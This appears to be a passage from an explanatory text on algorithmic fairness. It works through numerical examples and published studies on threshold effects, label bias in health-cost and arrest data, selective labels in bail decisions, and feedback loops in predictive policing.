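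The result depends on how many people are close to the threshold. Suppose the company instead recorded a qualification on a continuous scale, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.2 to 1.2 among men, and each full point added 50 percentage points to the chance of being hired. The effects on Y are the same as before, but some applicants are now just below the threshold, where 5 percentage points matter.

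| | Outcome | Prediction, PhD yes or no | Prediction, continuous scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 5 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Indirect effect | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Total gap | 15 points | 20 points | 30 points |

(The formula that Plecko and Bareinboim print, with amplification on both routes, fits the continuous scale, although they describe the PhD as a yes-or-no variable.)

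Plecko and Bareinboim also propose a way to regulate this, based on the business necessity doctrine in American disparate-impact law. The doctrine allows an employer to use some features that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Their proposal has a weak and a strong version. Under *weak business necessity*, the score may carry the effect that already exists in Y along an accepted route, but the threshold may add nothing to it. Under *strong business necessity*, the threshold may add any amount. If a regulator accepts the PhD as a hiring criterion, the company passes the strong version and fails the weak one, because the threshold turned 10 points into 20.

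The definition forbids any effect on the score or the margin complement along a route that is not accepted. The company therefore also fails on the direct route, even with the yes-or-no PhD, where an applicant's sex makes no difference to the final prediction. The direct effect of sex is 5 points on the score and −5 on the margin complement. The definition seems too strict if the company acts only on the prediction, though the score could do harm if somebody later used it with another threshold.

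### Thresholds in three datasets

Plecko and Bareinboim applied their method to three real datasets, with partly imagined stories about who would use the predictions.

One dataset covers intensive-care patients at a hospital in Boston. The outcome is death in hospital or a stay of more than 10 days in intensive care, and the model assigns the half of patients with the highest scores to the most acute unit. Among comparable patients, Black patients were less likely to get this care than white ones. The direct effects on the outcome and on the margin complement were both above zero, so the threshold widened a difference that already existed. A small minority of patients accounted for much of the threshold's part. Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that the indirect and spurious effects favoured Black patients. (By the definitions in the same paper, the negative signs they report would mean the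 opposite.)

The direct effect in the hospital's records may not be anyone's fault. The outcome depends mostly on who became gravely ill, and the model includes only a patient's race, age, sex, chronic health and five clinical measures. Two patients who are similar on these may differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

The second dataset contains the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The direct effect of race on recorded reoffending within two years was not significantly different from zero, but its direct effect on the COMPAS score was. On this route, the recorded outcome passes the fairness test but the score fails it, even before thresholding. An ideal score would not have shown this difference if the causal assumptions held. The indirect effect, by contrast, was smaller in the score than in the outcome. Applying a 50% threshold to the score then had a pronounced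 effect on all three routes.

The last dataset is a 2018 census sample of US government employees. In the story, a department gives a starting bonus to new employees whose predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 is above 50%. Men were more likely to earn that much than comparable women, and the threshold increased this direct effect. The indirect effect also favoured men, but the threshold's contribution to it was not significant, and neither was any spurious effect. The investigators in the story send the model back to have the threshold's direct effect reduced to zero. That would stop the bonus from widening the direct part of the pay gap, but the department would still base bonuses partly on an existing pay difference between men and women with similar jobs.

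### A first test that misjudges women

The examples so far begin with some gap in Y, however small. Ashurst and colleagues show that a model can introduce a gap in its predictions even when Y has no gap.

They imagine a music course that ends with a test, and a model that uses the result of an initial test to predict who will pass. Half of the women and half of the men have high musical aptitude. Of those with high aptitude, 95% pass the final test, and of those with low aptitude, 5% do, so men and women both pass at a rate of 50%. The initial test is biased against women, because all men with high aptitude pass it but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass it.

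These are the expected results of the initial test for 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| | Women, high aptitude | Women, low aptitude | Men, high aptitude | Men, low aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 450 | 25 | 500 | 25 |
| Failed | 50 | 475 | 0 | 475 |

If the designer trains the model to make as few errors as possible (*zero-one loss*), the model predicts that everyone who passed the initial test will pass the final one, and that everyone else will fail. It predicts that 475 women and 525 men will pass, a gap of 5 percentage points.

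If the designer uses squared error instead, the model gives each person the average outcome of people with the same initial result. Of the 1,000 people who passed the initial test, 950 have high aptitude, so their score is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Of the 1,000 who failed, 50 have high aptitude, so their score is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Women's scores average (475 × 0.905 + 525 × 0.095) / 1,000 = 0.48 and men's average 0.52, a gap of 0.04.

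Ashurst and colleagues measure the change with *introduced total variation*, the size of the gap in predictions minus the size of the gap in outcomes:

introduced total variation = |E[Ŷ | A = a] − E[Ŷ | A = b]| − |E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = b]|

The value here is 0.05 under zero-one loss and 0.04 under squared error. It is positive when the model enlarges the gap and negative when the model shrinks it. Because the definition ignores direction, a model that turned a 10-point advantage for men into a 10-point advantage for women would score zero.

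The 0.04 is also the parity gap that Rudoler and colleagues propose as a measure of fairness in the data. An auditor applying it to these records would find a disparity against women, although women and men pass the final test equally often. The disparity comes from the choice to record the initial test and leave out sex.

A prediction audit would catch the problem. Among people who later pass the final test, the yes-or-no model correctly predicts a pass for 95% of the men but only 86% of the women, so it violates equalized odds. Any model that introduces a gap in a yes-or-no outcome must violate that criterion.

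### Which models can introduce a gap

Ashurst and colleagues also identify the causal graphs in which the best available model can have a larger gap than its labels. Their results concern an *incentive*, meaning that every optimal predictor introduces a gap, so a designer cannot avoid it by choosing a different optimal predictor.

For an arbitrary training objective, a gap between men and women can be unavoidable if at least one input is statistically related to sex, the protected attribute, and also helps to predict the outcome when the other inputs are known. Some set of probabilities consistent with the graph will then make every optimal predictor introduce a gap. If no input meets both conditions, at least one optimal predictor treats men and women alike on average. Degree meets both in the hiring test, as does the initial test in the music course.

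Squared error belongs to a class of objectives under which the best prediction is the average outcome of people with the same inputs. For this class, fair outcomes can lead to unfair predictions only if the model also lacks the protected attribute as an input and adding it would improve the predictions. The hiring test doesn't meet this condition, because sex gives no further information about whether someone will pass once their degree is known. With squared error, the model predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between the sexes stays at 1.2 points.

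The music course does meet it. Sex and aptitude are unrelated across all the students, but both affect the initial test, so they are related among students with the same result. A woman who failed the initial test has about a 10% chance of having high aptitude, and a man who failed it has no chance. The model doesn't know their sex, so it gives them the same score, which is too low for the woman and too high for the man.

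An auditor can check the conditions with only a causal graph, before anyone has built the model or when a vendor keeps it secret. If the graph doesn't meet them, an optimal model need not introduce a gap. Meeting them shows only that a gap is possible, so Ashurst and colleagues tested how often one occurs. They generated random models with six variables, 1,000 that met the general condition and 1,000 that met the stricter one. Under zero-one loss, introduced total variation was above 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the general condition. Under an objective such as squared error, it was above 0.01 in 16% of those that met the stricter one.

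These percentages show that the effect doesn't depend on the carefully chosen numbers in the music course example. They are not estimates for real institutions, whose causal relations are not random, and 0.01 is a low threshold. Trained models are also rarely optimal, and a poor one can introduce a gap even when there is no incentive for one.

Designers sometimes try to prevent unfair predictions by balancing the training data so that each outcome is equally common in each group. Schrouff and colleagues (2024) report in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing often fails to remove the unwanted dependencies and can interfere with other remedies. Balancing would change nothing in the music course, because the final results are already balanced.

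### Adding sex to the inputs

Under squared error and similar objectives, a designer can remove the incentive by letting the model use the protected attribute. The ideal score then averages to each group's actual rate of Y = 1. For the music course, the scores become:

| | Sex not used | Women, sex used | Men, sex used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed initial test | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Failed initial test | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |

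For example, 450 of the 475 women who passed the initial test have high aptitude, a share of 94.7%, which gives an expected final pass rate of 0.903. Both sexes now average exactly 0.50, so the gap is gone. (The paper prints 0.01 for men who failed, but its stated pass rates give 0.05.)

Women who failed the initial test benefit, but the score for women who passed falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903. Passing is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for a woman, because the bias against high-aptitude women leaves a larger share of low-aptitude people among the women who passed. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that a talented woman who passed may consider this unfair, since the test was harder for women like her and the model still scores her below the men who did equally well.

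Such a model also looks different to an auditor who separates causal routes. If the women kept their initial results but received the scores that men get for those results, their average would fall from 0.50 to about 0.46. Sex therefore has a direct effect on the score of about 4 points in women's favour, and an indirect effect of the same size in men's favour through their better results on the initial test. Sex has neither effect on the final test. The overall gap between men and women is the same in the scores as in the final test, as it must be when sex is an input, but the direct and indirect effects differ because aptitude is unrecorded and affects both tests. An auditor who checks for direct discrimination will therefore object to the model that uses sex, while one who compares averages will object to the model that does not.

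The remedy fails if the school needs yes-or-no predictions and makes them by cutting the score at one half. Everyone who passed the initial test still has a score above one half and everyone who failed still has one below it, so the predictions are the same as before and the 5-point gap returns. The cut removes the difference between 0.136 and 0.050 among people who had failed, which is what closed the gap.

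Ashurst and colleagues mention that a designer can preserve the result by randomising, so that a student with a score of 0.136 gets a positive prediction 13.6% of the time. Both sexes would then get positive predictions half the time. But the predictions would be right only about 83% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the cut, and two students with identical records could get different predictions by chance. Neither problem arises when the prediction is itself an amount, such as a payment to an insurance customer, because no cut is needed.

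The remedy also assumes that the gap in Y is acceptable. At the school that marks women down, a score that used only audition marks had no gap between men and women. Adding sex to the score would bring back the committees' full 20-point gap.

### Bias amplification and its limits

Image recognition models can exaggerate patterns in their training data, which researchers call *bias amplification*. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined a well-known case in which a model labelled the objects in photographs and the gender of the people in them. An earlier team had measured an amplification of 0.040. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, although only 71.2% showed a man. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the prediction threshold so that the two rates matched, measured amplification fell to 0.001. The earlier team's more elaborate remedy had reduced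 it only to 0.021.

Wang and Russakovsky propose a measure that separates two kinds of error: predicting a task from a person's gender, such as assuming that a woman in a picture is cooking, and predicting gender from the task. For the first kind, with two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, their measure equals half the introduced total variation, provided that predictions and outcomes favour the same group. But it can miss a gap that a model creates where none existed. In the music course it equals zero, because it measures only the growth of an existing correlation and the final results have none.

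The measure also needs a benchmark. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how strongly it associated occupations with "he" or "she". The amplification was 0.137 against a benchmark where both pronouns are equally likely, 0.037 against how often the words occur together in English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The model's output was the same each time, so the differences depended entirely on which association the auditor regarded as correct.

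With criminal risk scores there is a record to compare with, but matching it is not enough. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification in the COMPAS predictions was close to zero at almost every threshold, while the false positive rates of the two racial groups differed widely at every realistic one. (This doesn't contradict the pronounced threshold effects that Plecko and Bareinboim found. They compared the predictions with the score and not with recorded outcomes, and they separated causal routes, whose effects can cancel in the total.)

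A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose the police re-arrest 50 of 100 defendants in group a and 30 of 100 in group b, and a tool labels 50 people in group a and 30 in group b high-risk. The gap is 20 points in both the outcomes and the predictions, so the tool does not amplify it. If 70% of the people labeled high-risk in each group are re-arrested, the tool wrongly labels 15 people in group a and 9 in group b. That is 30% of the people in group a who were not re-arrested and 13% of those in group b.

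Wang and Russakovsky advise against using low amplification as evidence that a risk score is fair. They consider the measure better suited to tasks where the labels are known to be true and matching them is desirable, such as detecting automated accounts on social media. A model that predicted every re-arrest correctly would have no amplification and no false positives, but it would reproduce any label bias in the arrest records.

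## Unfair outcomes, predictions that pass

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and 500 of each are qualified. The firm's reviewers pass all 500 qualified men, only 300 of the qualified women, and nobody who is unqualified. The recorded outcome Y is 1 for the 800 people they pass. Any model that copies Y exactly satisfies equalized odds and calibration, but here it selects 100% of the qualified men and only 60% of the qualified women.

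Let Q be the quality that Y is supposed to measure, which here is being qualified. From the firm's records, an auditor can calculate

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

which is 1 for both sexes. What matters to a qualified applicant is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Q = 1, A = a)

which is 1 for men and 0.6 for women. The audit counts the 200 women whom the reviewers overlooked as correct rejections.

A model that identified every qualified person would fail this audit. It would recommend 200 of the 700 women with Y = 0, or 29%, and none of the 500 men with Y = 0. It would also match only 90% of the labels, while the copy matches all of them. An auditor who checked accuracy and equalized odds would prefer the copy on both measures.

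Demographic parity does flag the copy, which recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women. But another firm could have the same records if its reviewers made no mistakes and only 300 of its female applicants were qualified. No criterion that uses only A, Y and Ŷ can distinguish the two firms, so the auditor needs evidence about Q that did not come from the reviewers.

### Flipping labels on purpose

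Researchers can measure how label bias affects a model by creating the bias themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, took seven datasets and changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training. They left the test data unchanged, then compared how many of the actual positives in each group the model found.

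In the Adult income data, a model trained on the original labels correctly identified high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Mislabeling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened this gap to 21 points, and mislabeling all of them widened it to 55. On a set of chest images, the same changes widened the gap between men and women from 1 point to 9 and 48, respectively. Removing every woman from the training data produced much smaller gaps than flipping all the labels, at 21 points for incomes and 6 for the images. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, leaving out the disadvantaged group often gave a smaller gap than including it.

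In the COMPAS data, by contrast, flipping every favourable label for Black defendants only changed the gap between white and Black defendants from 17 points to 15. Ceccon and colleagues explain this by how well the features reveal a person's group. Given a random man and a random woman from the Adult data, a classifier can tell them apart from the other features about 93% of the time. For race in the COMPAS data, the figure is 69%. When the features are only weakly related to race, a model cannot confine the false labels to one race. It also marks down white defendants with similar files, so the gap stays small while mistakes increase for both groups.

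An ordinary auditor has no unaltered labels to test against. (Strictly, neither did the researchers, since their test labels for COMPAS were still the official records of reoffending.) Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs only the data at hand. They train a model and check whether its scores separate positives from negatives less well in the disadvantaged group, because they expect biased labels to be harder to predict. This may work when reviewers' mistakes look random, but it would fail at the firm above if the reviewers followed a rule that a model could learn, because a model that learned the rule would separate passes from failures perfectly for both sexes.

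### A smaller gap and a new penalty

A model can also turn the bias in its labels into a different bias. Ashurst and colleagues imagine reviewers who score job applicants with degrees in mathematics or statistics. The two degrees are equally valuable and earn 5 points each, but the reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women, so every man gets 6 and every woman gets 4. There are as many men as women, and 80% of the mathematicians are men while 80% of the statisticians are women.

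A designer trains a model to predict these scores from the applicant's degree alone, using squared error. The best prediction is the average score of people with that degree:

mathematics: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

Men's predictions average 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 5.36, and women's average 4.64.

| Advantage of men over women | Reviewers' scores (Y) | Predictions (Ŷ) |
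|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 2 | 0.72 |
| Direct effect of sex | 2 | 0 |
| Effect through degree | 0 | 0.72 |

An auditor who compares raw gaps will conclude that the model has removed most of the unfairness, since introduced total variation is 0.72 − 2 = −1.28. An auditor who looks for direct discrimination will find none. The remaining gap of 0.72 points comes through applicants' degrees, which are reasonable to consider when hiring, so this auditor may accept it.

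But the reviewers never marked anyone down for studying statistics, and the model does. Statisticians had lower scores in the training data only because most of them were women. Ashurst and colleagues call the change along a chosen set of paths the *path-specific introduced effect*:

|effect on Ŷ along the paths| − |effect on Y along the paths|

The raw gap shrinks because the model drops a large penalty for being a woman (−2 on the direct path) and adds a smaller one for having a degree that women tend to choose (0.72 on the path through degree).

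The new penalty also falls on different people. A woman with a mathematics degree sees her score rise from 4 to 5.6. A woman with a statistics degree gets 4.4, slightly more than before but still less than her degree is worth. A man with a statistics degree falls from 6 to 4.4. He did not deserve the extra point he had before, but he is now 0.6 below what he deserves because most people who studied his subject are women.

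This can happen even if the original scores were fair. Ashurst and colleagues change the example so that reviewers reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. If the model has no record of coding experience, it will again mark down statisticians. A process audit could clear the reviewers, and a model audit that accepted degree as a legitimate route could clear the model, without anyone noticing that this route now has an effect it did not have before.

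Removing an unfair path during training doesn't solve the problem, because the effect can move to a path that the designer regards as fair. Adding sex to the inputs doesn't solve it either, because the model would then reproduce the reviewers' scores of 6 and 4. In this simple example, a designer could train the model with sex included, score each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, and take the average, which would be 5 for everyone. This would raise the mean squared error against the reviewers' scores from 0.64 to 1, but lower the error against what the degrees are worth from 0.36 to zero.

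### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-known example of label bias in practice comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were limited, so the tool gave each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

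The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could test the scores against both cost and health.

The tool predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But it predicted health badly, and at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions while white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses could understate the illness of people who seldom see a doctor, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

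Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a tool that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

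To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% by risk.

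| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but a designer who looked only at overall performance might have considered it unimportant, because all three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones.

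Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

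Later work has looked for ways to detect or reduce this kind of bias. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used a synthetic version of the hospital's data and kept future cost as the label. They compared a model that used everything on file with one that used only current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places were available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that can pick out the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, the method can find a better label only if someone has already recorded one.

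An error in a feature calls for a different remedy. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that uses family history, which medical records understate more for Black patients. Without race, the score underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the share of Black patients in the top half by predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4% and improved the score's calibration. This works because the model is fitted to recorded outcomes, so it can give a blank family history less weight for Black patients. Adding race to the cost-based tool could only have improved its cost predictions.

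### Arrests as a measure of crime

A hospital can replace cost with a measure of health, but a court has no equally direct measure of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, note that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. For some offences, researchers have measured conduct in other ways. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. They also cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that ticketing rates varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

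If arrests depend partly on where the police are, adding a person's neighbourhood to a risk score can make it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Consider two neighbourhoods of equal size. In each, half of the residents commit an offence in 80% of years and the other half in 20% of years. In a year when someone offends, the chance of arrest is 50% in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 25% in the other. Take two people, one from each neighbourhood, who were both arrested in exactly one of the past two years:

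| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of belonging to the high-offending half | 73% | 77% |
| Chance of offending next year | 64% | 66% |
| Chance of arrest next year | 32% | 17% |

The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood is slightly less likely to offend, because a year without an arrest is better evidence of good behaviour where the police are watching. But that person is almost twice as likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood gives that person a score of 0.32 and the other person 0.17, so it ranks them in the wrong order for likelihood of offending. A model that uses only their arrest records gives both 0.26.

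Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the feature under consideration, and suppose that for any given X the best prediction of Y is linear in Z, as it always is when Z has two values. Leaving Z out gives a lower expected squared error on Q, the true outcome, if

Cov(Q, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Adding a useful predictor of Y spreads the predictions further apart. If the extra spread runs in the opposite direction to Q, it moves the predictions away from the truth. When Y differs from Q only by random noise unrelated to the features, this cannot happen, and the usual advice to include everything holds.

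But an auditor can estimate only one of the two covariances from the records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained models to predict re-arrest, with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. Since they had no data on actual offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the model with location did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The real records are compatible with both assumptions, so the choice of features depends on a theory of how offences become arrests.

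*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses a similar example, in which arrests depend on both neighbourhood and unobserved behaviour. Modelling behaviour explicitly makes those assumptions easier to inspect, but the arrest records still can't confirm them.

The same uncertainty affects the debate about fairness constraints. Critics argue that the constraints make risk scores less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this accuracy is measured against re-arrests, not crimes. They report that the COMPAS data contain racial bias and that common regression models make it worse, and argue that a constraint can correct distortions in the re-arrest label instead of losing information about crime.

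The reply is right about what the usual accuracy figures measure. At the firm with the overlooked women, the model that found every qualified person also matched fewer labels. But we know that model is better because the example stipulates that the 200 women were qualified. With re-arrests, a drop in measured accuracy could come from correcting for errors in the label or from making worse forecasts, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which. Claiming an improvement requires evidence or an assumption about how far arrests misrepresent offending in each group.

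### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions produce selective labels, because a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if a judge releases them. The missing labels for detained defendants can make a biased model look fair even if every recorded label is correct.

Imagine a judge who sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants. If released, 20 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again. The remaining 80 and 60 are safe to release. The judge makes these decisions:

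| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defendants released | 72 of 80 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Risky defendants released | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All defendants released | 82 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

Now suppose a risk tool wrongly labels some safe defendants high-risk. Among the safe defendants the judge released, it mislabels 9 of the 72 white defendants and 6 of the 48 Black defendants, or 12.5% of each group. An auditor who has outcomes only for released defendants will find equal error rates. But suppose the tool also mislabels every safe defendant the judge detained, perhaps because the tool and the judge relied on the same misleading details in their files. Then it is wrong about 17 of the 80 safe white defendants (21%) and 18 of the 60 safe Black defendants (30%). The judge detained safe Black defendants more often, so the audit misses more of the tool's errors about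 them.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to audit the judge. The raw gap in release rates is 18 percentage points, but part of it reflects the difference in risk. In this example, the gap among defendants of equal risk is 10 points. An auditor cannot measure that gap directly, because nobody knows which of the detained defendants were safe to release.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way round this. Let R be the share of a group that a judge releases, m the share of those released who then misbehave, and μ the share of the whole group who would misbehave if released. The auditor can observe R and m. If μ were also known, then

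release rate of safe defendants = R(1 − m) / (1 − μ)

release rate of risky defendants = Rm / μ

For the Black defendants above, R is 0.64, m is 0.25 and μ is 0.4, which gives 0.48/0.6 = 80% and 0.16/0.4 = 40%, as in the table. The auditor needs to know only how common misbehaviour would have been in each group as a whole, not which detained defendants were safe.

New York City assigns cases to bail judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Arnold and colleagues use this to estimate μ. If a judge released everyone, the rate of misbehaviour among that judge's defendants would be μ. No judge does, but some come close. Suppose that 32% of released Black defendants misbehave under judges who release 80% of them, and 36% under judges who release 90%. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 40% at full release. The estimate depends on how one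 extends the line, but Arnold and colleagues report that their main finding holds under several methods.

The raw gap between white and Black release rates in New York was 6.8 percentage points. By the most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. At least 87% of judges released white and Black defendants of equal risk at different rates. Also adjusting for criminal history and type of charge reduced the gap from 4.2 points to 3.5, because part of the disparity comes through those features.

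Arnold and colleagues then used a more detailed model of the judges to look for causes. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges rely on group differences in average risk or in how informative the available evidence is. The estimates were precise enough that, in simulations, release quotas based on them nearly eliminated the disparity between defendants of equal risk. Quotas that equalised raw release rates instead left a small disparity against white defendants.

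The bail study is a process audit, because it examines what judges did. The same researchers extend the approach to prediction audits in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They show that an auditor needs four quantities: the average qualification of each racial group, and the covariance in each group between qualification and the algorithm's recommendation. With μ as the share of a group who are safe to release, and Ŷ = 1 as a recommendation to release,

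P(Ŷ = 1 | safe) = P(Ŷ = 1) + Cov(Ŷ, safe) / μ

The overall rate of recommendations is easy to observe, since an algorithm can score detained defendants too. The other quantities have to be estimated with a method that accounts for the missing outcomes, such as comparing judges.

Neither study corrects for label bias. The bail study explicitly counts a new arrest as misconduct and holds policing fixed, to isolate what the judges contribute. Arnold and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could raise the measured risk of Black defendants. Some of the 2.6 points that the study attributes to differences in risk may therefore come from differences in policing.

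## When predictions become part of the process

Once a model is in use, it helps produce the records that later models learn from. Suppose the music school follows the model that narrowed the committees' 20-point gap to 14 points by recommending 38 of every 100 women and 52 of every 100 men. These recommendations become this year's admissions, and next year's model learns from them. If the school retrains the model every year and its error rates stay the same, the gap will be about 10 points in the second year and 7 in the third. Each model satisfies equalized odds against the labels it learned from, but the narrower gap does not help women, whose admission rate falls from 40% to 36%. Their rate falls because each model rejects a fifth of the applicants its predecessor would have admitted and admits only a tenth of the rest.

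In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam describes the general pattern in which a decision causes an outcome, which someone may record as data for a later model. Lam notes that causal graphs can't represent such loops, since no chain of arrows may return to its start. Giving each variable a date avoids this problem. The existing records (Y₁) shape this year's predictions (Ŷ₁), which shape this year's decisions (D₁), which enter next year's records (Y₂).

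The two audits remain distinct. An auditor of Ŷ₁ examines how this year's model treats men and women, while an auditor of Y₂ examines how the new admissions came about. This year's model is now one of the causes of those admissions, as the old committees were of earlier ones. A process audit still doesn't need predictions from the model now under consideration, but it may have to examine an earlier model. Responsibility is also divided, since the vendor may be responsible for the model's errors, while the school is responsible for following its recommendations and for training the next model on the results.

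### Two districts with equal crime

Many police departments use past crime records to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 200 crimes a month. The police used to patrol North more, so their records list 60 crimes there and 40 in South. Software uses each district's share of the records so far to forecast its share of next month's recorded crime, and the department divides 100 patrols in the same proportion. Each patrol records one crime wherever it goes, and crimes that no patrol sees go unrecorded.

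In the first month, 60 patrols record 60 crimes in North and 40 patrols record 40 in South, exactly as the software forecast. The table also shows the results if the department instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

| | Records (North / South), patrols in proportion | North's share | Records (North / South), all patrols to the top district | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
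| Start | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| Month 1 | 120 / 80 | 60% | 160 / 40 | 80% |
| Month 2 | 180 / 120 | 60% | 260 / 40 | 87% |
| Month 3 | 240 / 160 | 60% | 360 / 40 | 90% |

An auditor who compares the proportional forecasts with recorded crime will find no error in any month, but North's surplus of recorded crimes grows from 20 to 80 even though the districts have equal crime. When all patrols go to one district, the police record crime only there. The software therefore correctly predicts where they will record crime every month, and it also satisfies equalized odds. North's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 90%, moving further from its true share.

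To find the problem, an auditor has to know how the police collected the records. If patrols are proportional, the patrol logs would be enough, since they show one crime per patrol in both districts. If nobody patrols South, the logs contain nothing about it, and the auditor needs a survey of residents or a month in which the department sends 50 patrols to each district.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) adds chance to this picture by modelling the records as an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in one district, and each black ball a recorded crime in the other. An officer draws a ball to decide which district to patrol, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if they find a crime.

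When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share averages 60% and lies between 55% and 65% in about two-thirds of cases. The initial imbalance therefore neither grows nor shrinks on average.

When crime rates differ even slightly, the imbalance does run away. If a visit to one district has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to the other has an 11% chance, the share of patrols going to the second district approaches 100%, whatever the urn held at the start. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would mean a split of about 48% to 52%. (Whether the police should patrol on this basis at all is a further, moral question.)

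Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of actual drug use. Policing in proportion to crime would have sent 57% of patrols to the busier district, but the simulated department ended up sending all of them there. Reports from residents weaken this feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district that no officer visits. Some of the distortion remains, though. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols rather than 57%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which they may not.

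The loop can start without a prejudiced police force. *FairSense* (2025) notes that a brief rise in crime or an inaccurate forecast can be enough. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates Baltimore and finds that patrols were spread more evenly across neighbourhoods on the first day than about a year later.

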